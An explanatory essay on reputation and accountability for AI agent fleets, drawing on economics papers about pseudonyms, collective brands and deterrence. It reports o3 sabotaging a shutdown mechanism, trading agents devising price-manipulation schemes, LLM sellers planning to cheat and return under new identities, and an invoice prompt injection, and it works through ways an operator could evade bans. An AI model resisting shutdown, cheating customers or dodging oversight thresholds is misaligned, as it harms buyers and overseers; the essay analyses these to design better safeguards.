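Selection requires scores that reflect real differences between agents. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that pools independent observations of the same agent. In a field study of 5,000 agents, its rating criteria distinguished between agents in actual use, though buyers must still act on the scores. Scores can help a buyer choose between the bookkeeping company and a competitor, but not among the company's equally reliable instances.

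Selection also deters the operator, which loses income when buyers go elsewhere. Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's commercial services, where the operator is identifiable. They expect it to fail in long chains of delegation, where the human who takes the blame may have understood or controlled little of what happened. They also expect it to fail in the extreme case where no human is responsible, such as when an abandoned agent keeps running or one agent starts another that nobody owns.

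A company that cannot control its subcontractors can still decide whether to use them, so some deterrence remains. Ownerless agents are a more serious problem, because buyers can avoid one with a bad record, but losing their business may not influence anyone's decisions. How much this matters depends on how common such agents become. Hu and colleagues point to agents that already control their own digital wallets, but their expectation that the wider web will follow is still a forecast.

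### Why human accountability may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues agree that a human should answer for what an agent does, so they support thin identity. They also want thick identity for agents or groups of agents with stable goals, because there is some misconduct that no human can prevent.

The responsible person may be dead, abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even when that person is solvent and in court, a deeper problem remains, because punishing them does not directly deter the agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree, under a legal system that can punish only Walmart. Walmart should pay if it encouraged the killings or could easily have prevented them. But the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it, so the law also needs a way to deter the employee.

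An operator may choose a good model, write careful instructions and still fail to foresee what its agent will do. Arbel and colleagues cite trading agents that, without being asked, developed schemes to inflate a share price and then sell. Checking every decision would prevent more of this, but would take much of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

Some argue that a penalty can influence an agent that does not suffer. Even bacteria change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. If a competent agent learns while it is running that a sanction has made its goal harder to reach, it should look for another way to reach that goal. This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence requires feelings, but it does not apply to an instance that has shut down before the sanction arrives.

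The sanction must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds, and only punishing both will deter them.

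Copies of a model could pursue separate goals or share one. If their goals are separate, penalizing one copy may not matter to another. If they share a goal, ruining one copy's reputation does little to set back that goal as long as another copy can carry on the work.

Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as a hint that models care about their other copies. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. The survival of other copies may matter to them, but they may also be reacting to the prompt's wording, so the result is weak evidence for deciding which agents to punish together.

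### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would require owners to disclose their identities and publicly record any transfer of ownership.

Each A-corp receives a digital key, and an action counts as the company's only if it carries a certificate matching that key. The owners give the key to an AI manager, which can grant other agents narrower permissions. In a bookkeeping A-corp, the manager might let one agent read invoices and another make payments up to $500. This supplies thin identity, because the victim of a wrongful payment could trace the certificate to the company and then to its owners.

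Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from the A-corp's need for resources. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp holds both. A careless or hostile subordinate could waste them or expose the A-corp to a lawsuit. The manager therefore has a reason to monitor subordinates and to share broad control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that do this badly should run out of resources and disappear. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

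If this worked, the A-corp would meet all three conditions for deterrence. It would outlast its instances, have assets and future business to lose, and be able to change how its agents work. Hu and colleagues call the proposal a constructive complement to their own argument, because it creates a stable party at the operator's level instead of looking for one inside the agent.

Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that AI agents are merely software by saying that their proposal needs only agents that respond to costs, whether or not they are conscious. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki fears that companies run by algorithms would mostly serve criminals and would settle wherever regulation was weakest. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could make access to American markets and computing power depend on compliance, and that customers would prefer companies they can hold to account.

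A third objection arose in May 2026, when Argentina's government asked Congress to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosed owners and revocable keys would make them easier to control. They concede that the Argentine bill lacks these safeguards. It makes a company liable for harm its agents cause, but gives victims no reliable way to find out which company's agents harmed them.

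The case for registering A-corps is stronger than the prediction that they will become coherent agents. An owner could replace the AI manager overnight, changing the company's goals but not its name or assets. An A-corp with few assets is also harder to deter. If it has $10,000, it has little more to lose from causing $50,000 of harm than from causing $10,000, unless its owners are liable for the rest or it has valuable future business. An owner could also escape an A-corp's bad reputation by founding another, unless whoever keeps the reputation scores uses the ownership register to link the two.

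## What does an operator gain if every new instance starts a new record?

The owner of an A-corp has to found another company to escape a bad reputation. If each instance has its own record, an operator only has to shut one instance down and start another, which the bookkeeping company already does every 20 tasks. Instance records help show which copy went wrong, but they also let an operator drop bad records, keep those that are good by chance, and spread misconduct across so many instances that no single record looks suspicious.

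### Finding the faulty copy

Suppose an invoice with hidden instructions hijacks an instance on its sixth task. Its record then shows five ordinary results followed only by failures. A marketplace that suspends any instance after three failures in a row would stop this one after its eighth task and spare the last twelve customers. The other 1,999 instances would keep working. Even fifteen failures in a row would lower the operator's pooled score by less than 0.04 of a percentage point.

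The rule does cause some false alarms. At a failure rate of 10%, a sound instance has about a 1.6% chance of failing three times in a row within 20 tasks, so the marketplace would wrongly suspend about 32 of the 2,000. This does little harm when a replacement takes seconds to start.

Instance records also help engineers find configuration mistakes. If the company starts 50 instances with last year's tax rates, the failures will cluster in those 50, and an engineer can compare their settings with those of the other instances.

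The company can find a faulty copy in its private logs, and the marketplace can suspend that copy while still keeping track of who runs it. Neither step requires customers to treat each instance as if it had no history. Problems arise when customers can see only the instance's own short record.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community whose members can change names freely. Members meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the members, α, leaves for good, and the same number of new people join. Anyone can look up a name's history, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old member with a new name.

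When names are permanent, members can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate only with those who cheated in the previous round. The prospect of one bad round is enough to keep people honest. This fails when members can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. If members instead threatened to stop cooperating altogether the first time anyone cheated, one accident, or one member who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation for everybody.

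In a more robust arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who cheat them some of the time. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again.

How often must established members collect these dues? Take α = 0.1, so that 10% of members leave after each round. Cheating gains a member 1 point now. There is a 90% chance that the member is still there in the next round, this time as a newcomer. If established members are collecting dues in that round, the newcomer does worse by 2 points against an established partner and by 1 point against another newcomer, or 1.9 points on average. Cheating therefore stops paying once members collect dues in a share *x* of rounds such that

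0.9 × 1.9 × *x* ≥ 1,

which makes *x* about 59%.

The dues reduce the community's payoff by α / (2 − α) of what full cooperation would earn, or about 5% in this case. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when the community is large and mistakes are rare but still happen. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free, and much of it falls on honest newcomers. In practice the dues take milder forms. A new seller may have to accept lower prices, and people who traded game cards online expected the partner without a reputation to send the cards first.

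A score-keeper faces the same choice when setting a newcomer's starting score. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a variant of the trust score formula in which a new agent starts at 2/3 and drops to 1/2 after one false report. If valid and false reports carry equal weight, the agent needs two valid reports to get back to 2/3, whereas a new name would restore that score immediately.

Dues work less well on a fleet of short-lived instances. They deter cheating among Friedman and Resnick's members because an honest member rarely has to pay them twice, but the bookkeeping company would pay them for each of its 2,000 instances even if it never cheated. Friedman and Resnick also assume that members don't know when they will leave, because a member who knows a round is their last has no reason to behave well in it. The company knows that each instance will stop after its twentieth task.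 On that task, the instance's reputation is about to become worthless, and its replacement will owe dues whether or not the instance cheats.

### Fees, bonds and names issued once

An entry fee makes new names expensive more directly than mistreating newcomers does, and it wastes less because somebody receives the money. The right amount is hard to set. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given fee bothers wealthy members only a hundredth as much as it bothers poor ones, so deterring a wealthy cheat would take a fee of about 111 points (0.9 × 0.01 × 111 ≈ 1). A poor member who stays for the expected ten rounds can earn only about 10 points, so that fee would keep poor members out.

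A fee for each instance has the same weakness. A $5 fee would add 25 cents to the cost of each of the bookkeeping company's tasks but would barely deter an operator planning to steal $500 on one job. Existing blockchain registries charge only a network fee. A bond is fairer to honest operators, who get their money back, but it needs an authority that everyone trusts to decide who has cheated.

Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one per community, so using it amounts to a promise not to come back as someone else. People can still join under ordinary names, but others will distrust them.

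The name need not reveal who holds it. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper. The intermediary checks who is applying and signs the outside of the envelope, which copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant now has a signed name that the intermediary has never seen. Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature.

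This remedy can't work if the identifiers go to instances, because every new instance would qualify for one. They have to go to a party that cannot copy itself, which for commercial agents is usually the operator. Even then, the issuer would need to decide whether a company and its subsidiaries count as one applicant. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge a similar loophole, in which one person uses other people's identities to collect several names.

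### When a good reputation is worth spending

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists "oscillation" as a separate attack from whitewashing. In oscillation, someone builds up a good reputation and then exploits it, possibly more than once.

*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models the decision to abandon a record and start a new one. An agent's record has a level, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which measures how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business customers give the agent. In each period the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee or steal part of the money they entrusted to it. If it steals, it loses its record and starts again with a very low level and maturity.

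The agent stays honest if this period's fees, plus the value of carrying on with its present record, are worth at least as much as the theft plus the value of starting again. This is hard to calculate in general, because the record keeps changing and the agent also decides how much to spend on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore also solve a simpler case, in which records change so slowly that the volume of business stays practically constant. There the agent stays honest if

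(*f* − *as*)*v* / (1 − β) ≥ (θ − *s*)*v* − *k* + β*V*₀.

The symbols mean:

- *v*: the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period
- *f*: the agent's fee, as a share of that business
- θ: the share of the business that the agent can steal
- *s*: the stake, a deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats, also as a share of the business
- *a*: the cost per period of tying up each dollar of stake
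- *k*: the cost of starting again
- β: what a dollar in the next period is worth now
- *V*₀: the value of the new identity

The left side is the sum of all future fees, minus the cost of keeping money in the stake. The right side is the proceeds of the theft, minus the forfeited stake and the reset cost, plus the value of the new identity from the next period on.

This example uses values from the paper's numerical tests, scaled so that a perfect record attracts $1,000 of business per period. The fee is 6%, the agent can steal 70%, a reset costs $50, and a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents now. A restarted identity attracts $10 of business. Two agents both have a reputation level of 0.9, but one has a short record (maturity 0.1) and the other a long one (maturity 0.9). In these tests, business is proportional to the square root of level times maturity, so the agent with the short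 record attracts $300 and the one with the long record attracts $900.

| | Short record, $300 of business | Long record, $900 of business |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest, no stake | $180 | $540 |
| Cheat and restart, no stake | $165 | $585 |
| Stay honest, 10% stake | $171 | $513 |
| Cheat and restart, 10% stake | $135 | $495 |

Without a stake, the agent with the long record earns $54 in fees per period, a stream worth 54 / (1 − 0.9) = $540. If it cheats, it takes $630, pays $50 to reset and has a new identity worth about $5, which totals $585. The agent with the longer record is therefore the one that cheats, although both have the same reputation level.

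A better record brings in more money to steal as well as more fees. In this example, each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the possible theft but only 60 cents to the value of future fees. The reset cost covers the difference until business reaches about $446, after which cheating is more profitable than honesty. Whether a better reputation encourages cheating or honesty depends on how much the agent values future income. If a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents now, each extra dollar of business adds $1.20 to the value of future fees, so a better reputation strengthens the case for honesty. Gatta and colleagues link the value of future income to how often customers arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to protect its reputation.

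A stake of 10% is enough to keep both agents honest in this example, where tying up the money costs 3% per period. But Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents spend less on quality as the required stake rises, because each job then earns them less.

Newcomers do badly in this example, since a restarted identity gets $10 of business and practically never grows. But if customers gave new identities more than about $78 per period, an agent would earn most by cheating in every period and starting again each time. This limit is the $50 reset cost divided by 0.64, the difference between the theft and the fee. If a reset cost 5 cents, the limit would fall to about 8 cents. Friedman and Resnick's conclusion about distrusting newcomers therefore also holds in this different model.

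Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing a cheat to start again deters cheating better than letting it keep its damaged name and part of its reputation. This holds only if newcomers start with a lower reputation than the cheat would have kept. A whitewasher benefits when a blank record attracts more business than a bad one.

The model follows one identity at a time, but deterrence is even weaker when an operator runs a fleet. The bookkeeping company replaces every instance after 20 tasks, so it pays the reset cost whether or not the instance cheats. On an instance's last task, no future fees are at risk, so only the stake deters cheating. With the same figures, the stake would have to be about 66% of the business, and tying up that much money would consume about a third of the fee.

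### AI sellers in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents notice these opportunities. In its simulated market, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, played both the sellers and the buyers. Sellers earned $4 on a high-quality product, $1 on a low-quality product sold honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product passed off as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

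Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Averaged over five runs, every seller planned to cheat as the market neared its end, and about 63% showed an intention to drop their identity and return under a new one. Lei and colleagues say that some sellers did re-enter the market this way. No one had told them to, although they had been given profit as their goal. Stated plans are weaker evidence than actions, and asking sellers about a trick may give them the idea.

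In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false, so a successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit from cheating into a $2 loss. Sales of misrepresented products fell from about 46 per run to 14, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. A deposit works as well in the last round as in the first because its effect doesn't depend on future business.

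The size of the effect is uncertain, because how much these agents cheat evidently depends heavily on how the experimenters set up the market. When Lei and colleagues let the sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure, misrepresented sales without deposits averaged only 7 to 10 per run. During a simulated price war, deposits made little difference, with 8 such sales compared with 10.

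### Keeping the lucky records

An operator can also mislead customers without cheating any of them. About 243 of the bookkeeping company's 2,000 instances (0.9²⁰, or 12%) finish with perfect records and trust scores of 0.955 by luck, although they are no more reliable than the rest.

Suppose the company stops retiring every instance after 20 tasks. It keeps the 243 with perfect records, advertises their scores, and replaces the other 1,757 with new instances. A customer who trusts the score of 0.955 expects 4.5% of tasks to fail, or about 221 failures if each of the 243 instances does 20 more tasks. Their true failure rate is 10%, so they will fail about 486 times.

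If the company repeated the selection, about 30 of the 243 instances would complete another 20 tasks without a failure and reach a score of 0.976. It could also save time by dropping each instance at its first failure and starting another. The last column of the table shows the average number of tasks needed to produce one perfect record this way.

| Length of perfect record | Chance for one instance | Trust score | Average tasks needed |
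|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 59% | 0.857 | 7 |
| 20 tasks | 12% | 0.955 | 72 |
| 40 tasks | 1.5% | 0.976 | 667 |
| 100 tasks | 0.003% | 0.990 | 376,000 |

An instance can easily get a good short record by luck, but is very unlikely to get a good long one that way. Customers could protect themselves by insisting on a perfect record of 100 tasks, but an honest operator with a 10% failure rate couldn't realistically supply one either. A long record with a few failures is more credible, and an instance that stops after 20 tasks can't build one.

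Investment companies have used the same method in mutual fund "incubation", where a company starts several funds privately and later opens some of them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation outperformed others by 3.5%, adjusted for risk. They attracted more money when they opened, but the advantage then disappeared. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds. One returned 30% and drew more than $2 billion from investors, who did not know how the firm had chosen it. Its later performance was mediocre.

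Luck is only part of the explanation. *Star Creation*, a paper that calls for stricter regulation of incubation, points out that some companies also subsidise their private funds and stop once the public can invest. An operator could similarly give new instances easy tasks or extra human checking until their scores look good. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies also release many funds that did badly in incubation, often because funds of that type attract a lot of money. So a seller who starts many records does not always pick the best, though the average incubated fund did outperform.

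Evans's work also suggests a remedy. Leaving out young funds removed the bias, as did using the date on which a fund received its public ticker symbol, but leaving out small funds did not. In the bookkeeping case, the equivalent would be to ignore the first 20 tasks of each of the 243 survivors and score only what they did after the company chose to keep them. That works if the company selects once, at a known time. If it drops instances continually, a customer also needs to know how many it started. A perfect record is much less impressive when the company started 2,000 instances, but the customer can see that number only if the marketplace links each instance to its operator.

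### Spreading misconduct thinly

A marketplace might ban any agent that collects three complaints of overcharging. Suppose the bookkeeping company wants to overcharge 300 customers by $50 each, for a total of $15,000. If 100 instances overcharge three customers each, the marketplace bans all 100, but if 300 instances overcharge one customer each, it bans none, because each has only one complaint. The company's 2,000 instances could overcharge two customers each, or 4,000 in total, without triggering a ban.

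Banning an agent after one complaint would catch these instances, but it would also let any mistaken or malicious customer get an honest agent banned. The operator would lose little from such a ban, because it could wait to overcharge until each instance's twentieth task, and the complaint would then arrive after the instance had shut down.

Ordinary failures make deliberate overcharging even harder to detect. If customers complain about every failed task, a three-complaint rule would ban about 646 of the company's 2,000 instances even if the company had done nothing dishonest. To keep wrongful bans below 1%, the marketplace would have to wait for seven complaints. An instance could then receive six, some of them for deliberate overcharging, and keep working.

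The instances don't need to coordinate, because the company can put one line in their shared instructions telling them to add a charge to a certain type of invoice. Each victim sees one odd charge of $50, which may not seem worth pursuing, and each instance's record shows what looks like one mistake. Someone who could see all 300 complaints together would notice that they involve the same amount, the same type of invoice and the same company. A pooled record would at least bring the complaints together, but 300 overcharges in 40,000 tasks is less than 1% and might not stand out in an average.

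## Does one shared operator record improve behaviour?

A single record for the whole bookkeeping company removes the main reward for starting fresh instances. If an instance pays an invoice twice on its last task, the failure stays on the company's record after the instance shuts down, and the replacement starts with the same score. The company also can't keep 243 lucky records and discard the rest, because every outcome counts. Whether a shared record makes anyone work harder is less clear. Someone who controls all the work has more to lose under a shared record, but someone who controls only a small part can leave others to bear most of the damage.

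### Global and local players

*Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) models both effects. A "global" player works in several markets, and each market also has a "local" player who works only there. In a hamburger chain, for example, headquarters supplies the meat to every outlet, and each outlet's owner runs its kitchen. A meal is good only if both make an effort, but effort costs them money and customers can't see it. Afterwards, customers see only a noisy signal of quality, so careful work can look bad and careless work can look good.

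Each market can have its own brand name, or all of them can share one. With separate names, customers in each market react only to that market's signals. With a shared name, they see how many signals were bad across all markets, but not which markets the bad ones came from.

In either case, customers keep the sellers careful by threatening to stop buying for good. Because customers cannot tell bad luck from bad work, they sometimes abandon sellers who did nothing wrong. The better branding arrangement keeps all the sellers careful while losing the least business this way.

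### Why pooling disciplines a global player

Suppose a job sells for $100 and doing it carefully costs the seller $20. A careful job goes visibly wrong 10% of the time and a careless one 50%.

The first case is a seller that works in one market under its own name. Being careless saves it $20 per job but raises the chance of a bad result by 40 percentage points. Care is worthwhile only if a bad result costs the seller an average of at least $50 in lost future business (0.4 × $50 = $20). But even a careful seller gets a bad result on one job in ten through bad luck, so a $50 loss each time costs it an average of $5 per job.

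Suppose one seller, the global player, serves two markets under a shared name, and there are no local players who need an incentive. Customers leave only if both jobs in the same period go wrong, which happens 1% of the time if the seller is careful in both markets and 5% of the time if it is careless in one. Carelessness in one market saves the seller $20 but adds four percentage points to the risk, so a double failure must cost it $500 to cancel that saving (0.04 × $500 = $20). A careful seller still suffers a double failure in 1% of periods, which costs it $5 per period on average, or $2.50 per job, half the cost under separate names.

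Being careless in both markets is even less attractive. It saves $40 but raises the chance of a double failure to 25%, for an expected loss of $120.

Nocke and Strausz call this the informativeness effect. The same threat now discourages poor work on two jobs, and customers carry it out only when the evidence is strong. The waste shrinks toward zero as the number of markets grows, provided the seller cares enough about future income. When only the global player's effort matters, a shared name is never worse than separate ones.

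### Why local players free-ride

If each market belongs to a different local player and only the local players' effort matters, a double failure loses the careless player the business of only one market. Carelessness still raises the chance of a double failure from 1% to 5%, so that business alone must be worth $500 to keep the player careful. Bad luck then costs a careful player $5 per job on average, the same as under its own name.

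If each player's future business is worth only $60, double failures are too rare for the loss of customers after them to deter anyone. Customers would also have to leave after about nine in ten single failures, and bad luck would then cost a careful player $10.50 per job. Much of that loss comes from the other player's bad results, which the careful player can't control (the free-rider effect). With only local players, sharing a name never helps, and it does harm unless the players give future income nearly as much weight as present income.

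Real franchises have this problem. Nocke and Strausz cite a 2014 undercover report that exposed poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne. The company tried to blame the outlets, but German customers blamed the brand.

Usually both kinds of player matter. Suppose each bears half the $20 cost of careful work. If they also split the $100 price equally, the shared name does no better than separate names, because customers must still give the local player enough reason to work carefully. The players do better if the local player gets more of the income, and the best split in this example is $63.33 for the local player and $36.67 for the global one. After each pays $10 for effort, the local player keeps $53.33 and the global player keeps $26.67. The global player earns that amount in both markets, so each has the same total at stake.

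The table gives the loss per job from bad luck with two markets, assuming the players are patient enough for customers to leave only after double failures.

| Whose effort matters | Separate names | Shared name |
|---|---|---|
| Global player only | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Local players only | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Both equally, income split equally | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Both equally, local player's share raised to 63% | $5.00 | $3.75 |

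Nocke and Strausz find that the best size for a shared brand depends on the firm's patience. A firm with four products does best with four separate names at low patience, two names covering two products each at middling patience, and one name at high patience. With the figures above, four careful jobs all go wrong only once in 10,000 periods. A penalty that rare deters only a seller with a lot of future business to lose. A rule that required fewer failures would punish more often, but it would also punish careful sellers more often.

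As long as local players bear some of the cost, there is a limit to how large a brand can grow before effort collapses. More patience raises the limit, but some waste remains even for very patient players in a very large brand. In the example, this waste would be $2.50 per job, because the local players bear half the cost of effort and pooling does not reduce their half of the original $5.

### Who is the local player in an agent service?

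Nocke and Strausz's model is about brands, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy. How well it fits depends on who decides how carefully an agent works and who keeps the money.

If the bookkeeping company chooses the model, writes the instructions and pays for the checking, it is the global player behind all 2,000 instances. The instances have no income of their own to protect, so there are no local players, and a shared record improves behaviour more than separate records would. Suppose the company cuts back on checking and its failure rate rises from 10% to 11%. Nobody could notice this in one instance's record of 20 tasks, but in the pooled record of 40,000 tasks the expected number of failures rises from 4,000 to 4,400. A marketplace that raised an alarm at 4,200 failures would wrongly accuse a careful company about once in 2,300 batches of 40,000 tasks, and would miss the change less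 than once in 1,000 batches.

The calculation treats failures as independent, but a hidden fault in the shared model could push even a careful company past 4,200. The marketplace would therefore have to raise its alarm threshold, which would make small lapses easier to hide. Nocke and Strausz also assume independent signals, so pooling probably helps less for copies of one model than their results suggest.

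Free-riding returns when people outside the operator make some of the decisions. Suppose the bookkeeping company licenses its name to 50 accounting firms, each of which writes its own instructions and decides whether a person checks payments. A firm that skips the check keeps all the savings, while the other 49 bear most of the lost trade. Customers who configure their own agents create a similar problem, because their vague instructions lower the company's score. Agents pursuing their own goals could also free-ride, though it is disputed whether a penalty can affect those goals.

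The company could respond by leaving the firms a larger share of the fees or by licensing fewer of them. It could also do more of the work itself. Nocke and Strausz suggest this may help explain why Amazon stores and ships goods for independent sellers. For example, the bookkeeping company could check every payment for duplicate invoices itself, even if a local firm could do it more cheaply.

Another option is to inspect the firms and expel the careless ones. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) models small producers who sell too little for customers to learn much about any one of them. A shared name gives customers more evidence, which makes a good reputation worth more to every member. If the brand can observe members' investments and expel those who don't invest, a larger brand always gives its members more reason to invest. Without such monitoring,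 a shared name helps only if investment makes a large difference to quality and the brand is not too large.

Nocke and Strausz's model assumes that customers see only the pooled total, but real buyers often know more. When airlines learned of problems at Boeing's assembly lines in Charleston, they refused aircraft assembled there. Similarly, an accounting firm can free-ride much less if customers can see which firm configured the agent that failed.

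### Coasting on a good name

The owner of a very good reputation can be tempted to stop trying. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) shows that sharing a name can reduce this temptation.

Their example is a limousine company with two drivers, Adam and Brian. Only a competent driver can give a better ride by making an effort. The company assigns each customer to a driver at random, and customers read reviews of the last two rides before paying. The company can show or hide the drivers' names in the reviews.

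Suppose 80% of drivers are competent. A competent driver who makes an effort gives a good ride 90% of the time. Incompetent drivers and drivers who make no effort never do. A good ride is worth $100 to the customer, who pays the expected value. If reviews name the drivers, customers know Adam is competent once he has given one good ride. His next customer will then pay $90 whether his latest ride was good or bad, so he has no immediate reason to make an effort.

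If the reviews hide the names, a good ride proves only that at least one driver is competent. The next customer will pay $85 after two good rides but $64 after a good ride followed by a bad one. Adam's effort therefore still affects the price, though Brian has an even chance of collecting it.

Free-riding appears one step later, when customers read the review of today's ride alongside the review of the next one. If Brian might give the next ride, Adam can rely on him to keep up the company's reputation. Shared reviews therefore work better when drivers care mostly about the near future. If effort almost always produces a good ride, shared reviews work better no matter how patient the drivers are.

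Customers' initial beliefs also matter. In this setting, where a good ride proves competence, hiding drivers' names helps most when customers already expect most drivers to be competent. If they expect most to be incompetent, named reviews give a good driver more reason to stand out. The pattern reverses when effort guarantees a good ride and a single bad ride proves incompetence. A shared name then helps a driver who starts out distrusted, because one bad ride no longer proves that driver incompetent.

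The result applies most directly to separate businesses that share a name, such as the 50 accounting firms. It also depends on customers having short memories. Neeman and colleagues' basic model uses two rides, so each one matters a great deal. One more failure barely changes an average of 40,000 outcomes, so the temptation to make less effort returns.

### Inheriting a bad name

People who join a group with a poor reputation may suffer for things they didn't do. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) shows how this can make them behave badly too.

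Some members of his group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who do whatever benefits them most. Customers know how common each type is but have only imperfect information about each member's record. They also don't know how long a member has been around, so a clean record might belong to someone who has not yet had a chance to cheat.

Suppose 30% of members are honest, 20% are cheats and 50% are opportunists. Each period, one member in ten leaves and a new one joins. If a member has ever cheated, a customer finds out half the time. Customers offer a better job, worth an extra $100 to the member, only when they are at least 75% sure of honest treatment. Cheating gains a member $20 in any job, and members value a dollar next period at 80 cents.

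In normal times an opportunist stays honest, because cheating from now on would bring in $100 in total, but exposure would cost $200 in better jobs. Customers can be about 88% sure of a member whose record looks clean, so they offer the better job.

Then, for one period only, the gain from cheating becomes so large that every opportunist cheats. This permanently damages their records, so they keep cheating, since it does them no further harm. Even if every opportunist who joins later behaves honestly, customers can at first be only 51% sure of a clean-looking member, and their confidence stays below 75% for nine periods.

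For nine periods, a newcomer can expect no better jobs, however honest. Cheating throughout earns an opportunist about $87 and puts at most $34 of later income at risk. Opportunists therefore cheat, the next newcomers face the same suspicion, and the opportunists among them cheat too. Customers never regain their trust, even after everyone involved in the original scandal has left.

Tirole also applies the model to firms whose customers see only average quality. A car buyer doesn't know who built the car and so can't punish a careless worker, but the manufacturer can dismiss one. The threat of dismissal works while the firm has a good reputation, because a job there is worth keeping. After a period of lax management, the firm may never restore its reputation by dismissing only the workers it catches, and may have to dismiss everyone, including honest workers.

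The bookkeeping company can replace all its instances in minutes, but this doesn't help if the new ones have the same fault. Even after the company fixes the fault, its overall failure rate falls slowly. If one batch of 40,000 tasks has a 30% failure rate and every later batch of that size has the usual 10%, the company needs 19 later batches to bring its overall rate down to 11%. Unlike Tirole's newcomers, the new instances don't give up on honesty because of the bad record, but the company may decide that repairing its name costs more than starting again under a new one. Giving older outcomes less weight would speed up its recovery, but it would also help a company that had cheated.

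### What one failure costs in a large average

If one of the 2,000 instances fails all 20 of its tasks instead of the usual two, the company's pooled failure rate rises by 0.045 percentage points (18 extra failures in 40,000 tasks), and its trust score is still 0.900 to three decimal places. Chance alone typically changes the total number of failures by about 60 from one batch to the next.

The company can use this margin deliberately. Suppose it drops all checking for 1% of its customers, and half of their 400 tasks then fail. That adds about 160 failures and brings the expected total to 4,160, still below the alarm at 4,200. In Nocke and Strausz's model, too, a patient global player's main temptation is to be careless in one market rather than in all.

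Growth makes each failure a smaller part of a company's average, but this lets the company escape punishment only if customers ignore small changes. Suppose each percentage point on the failure rate costs the company $20,000 in lost profit. One failure in 40,000 tasks raises the rate by 0.0025 of a point and costs $50. If the company becomes ten times larger, a failure raises the rate only a tenth as much, but each point now costs $200,000, so the failure still costs $50. In practice, however, customers see rounded scores and may react only when a score crosses some threshold, so a small change may cost the company nothing.

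The bigger weakness is that a simple average counts every failure equally. In this example, a misfiled receipt and a $50,000 theft each cost the company $50. An average can therefore deter a general decline in quality while barely punishing a rare, serious offence.

Weighting failures by the money involved makes large thefts count for more. If the average invoice is $500, the company handles $20 million over 40,000 tasks. A $50,000 theft is 0.25% of that, so it raises a value-weighted failure rate a hundred times as much as an unweighted one. But buyers may still miss the theft if they round the score to the nearest whole number. Some harms, such as leaking a customer's bank details, also have no obvious price.

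The company can also lower its failure rate without improving its work. If it adds 40,000 trivial tasks that never fail, the rate drops from 10% to 5%. Separate scores for different kinds of work would prevent this, but each score would be based on fewer observations.

A penalty for each event avoids dilution because its effect doesn't depend on the size of the company's record. If a theft brings in $500 and the marketplace detects half of all thefts, a penalty of just over $1,000 makes stealing unprofitable on average. The marketplace could take the money from a deposit, as in the simulated market described earlier, or publish each serious event separately from the score.

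However, the penalty should not be an automatic ban. Suppose even a careful operator has a grave accident once in 10,000 tasks on average. An operator that completes 40,000 tasks then has a 98% chance of at least one, while an operator that completes 400 has a 4% chance. A one-strike rule would ban nearly every large operator, careful or not, and encourage the others to stay small. A charge of $1,000 per accident would cost both operators an average of 10 cents per task.

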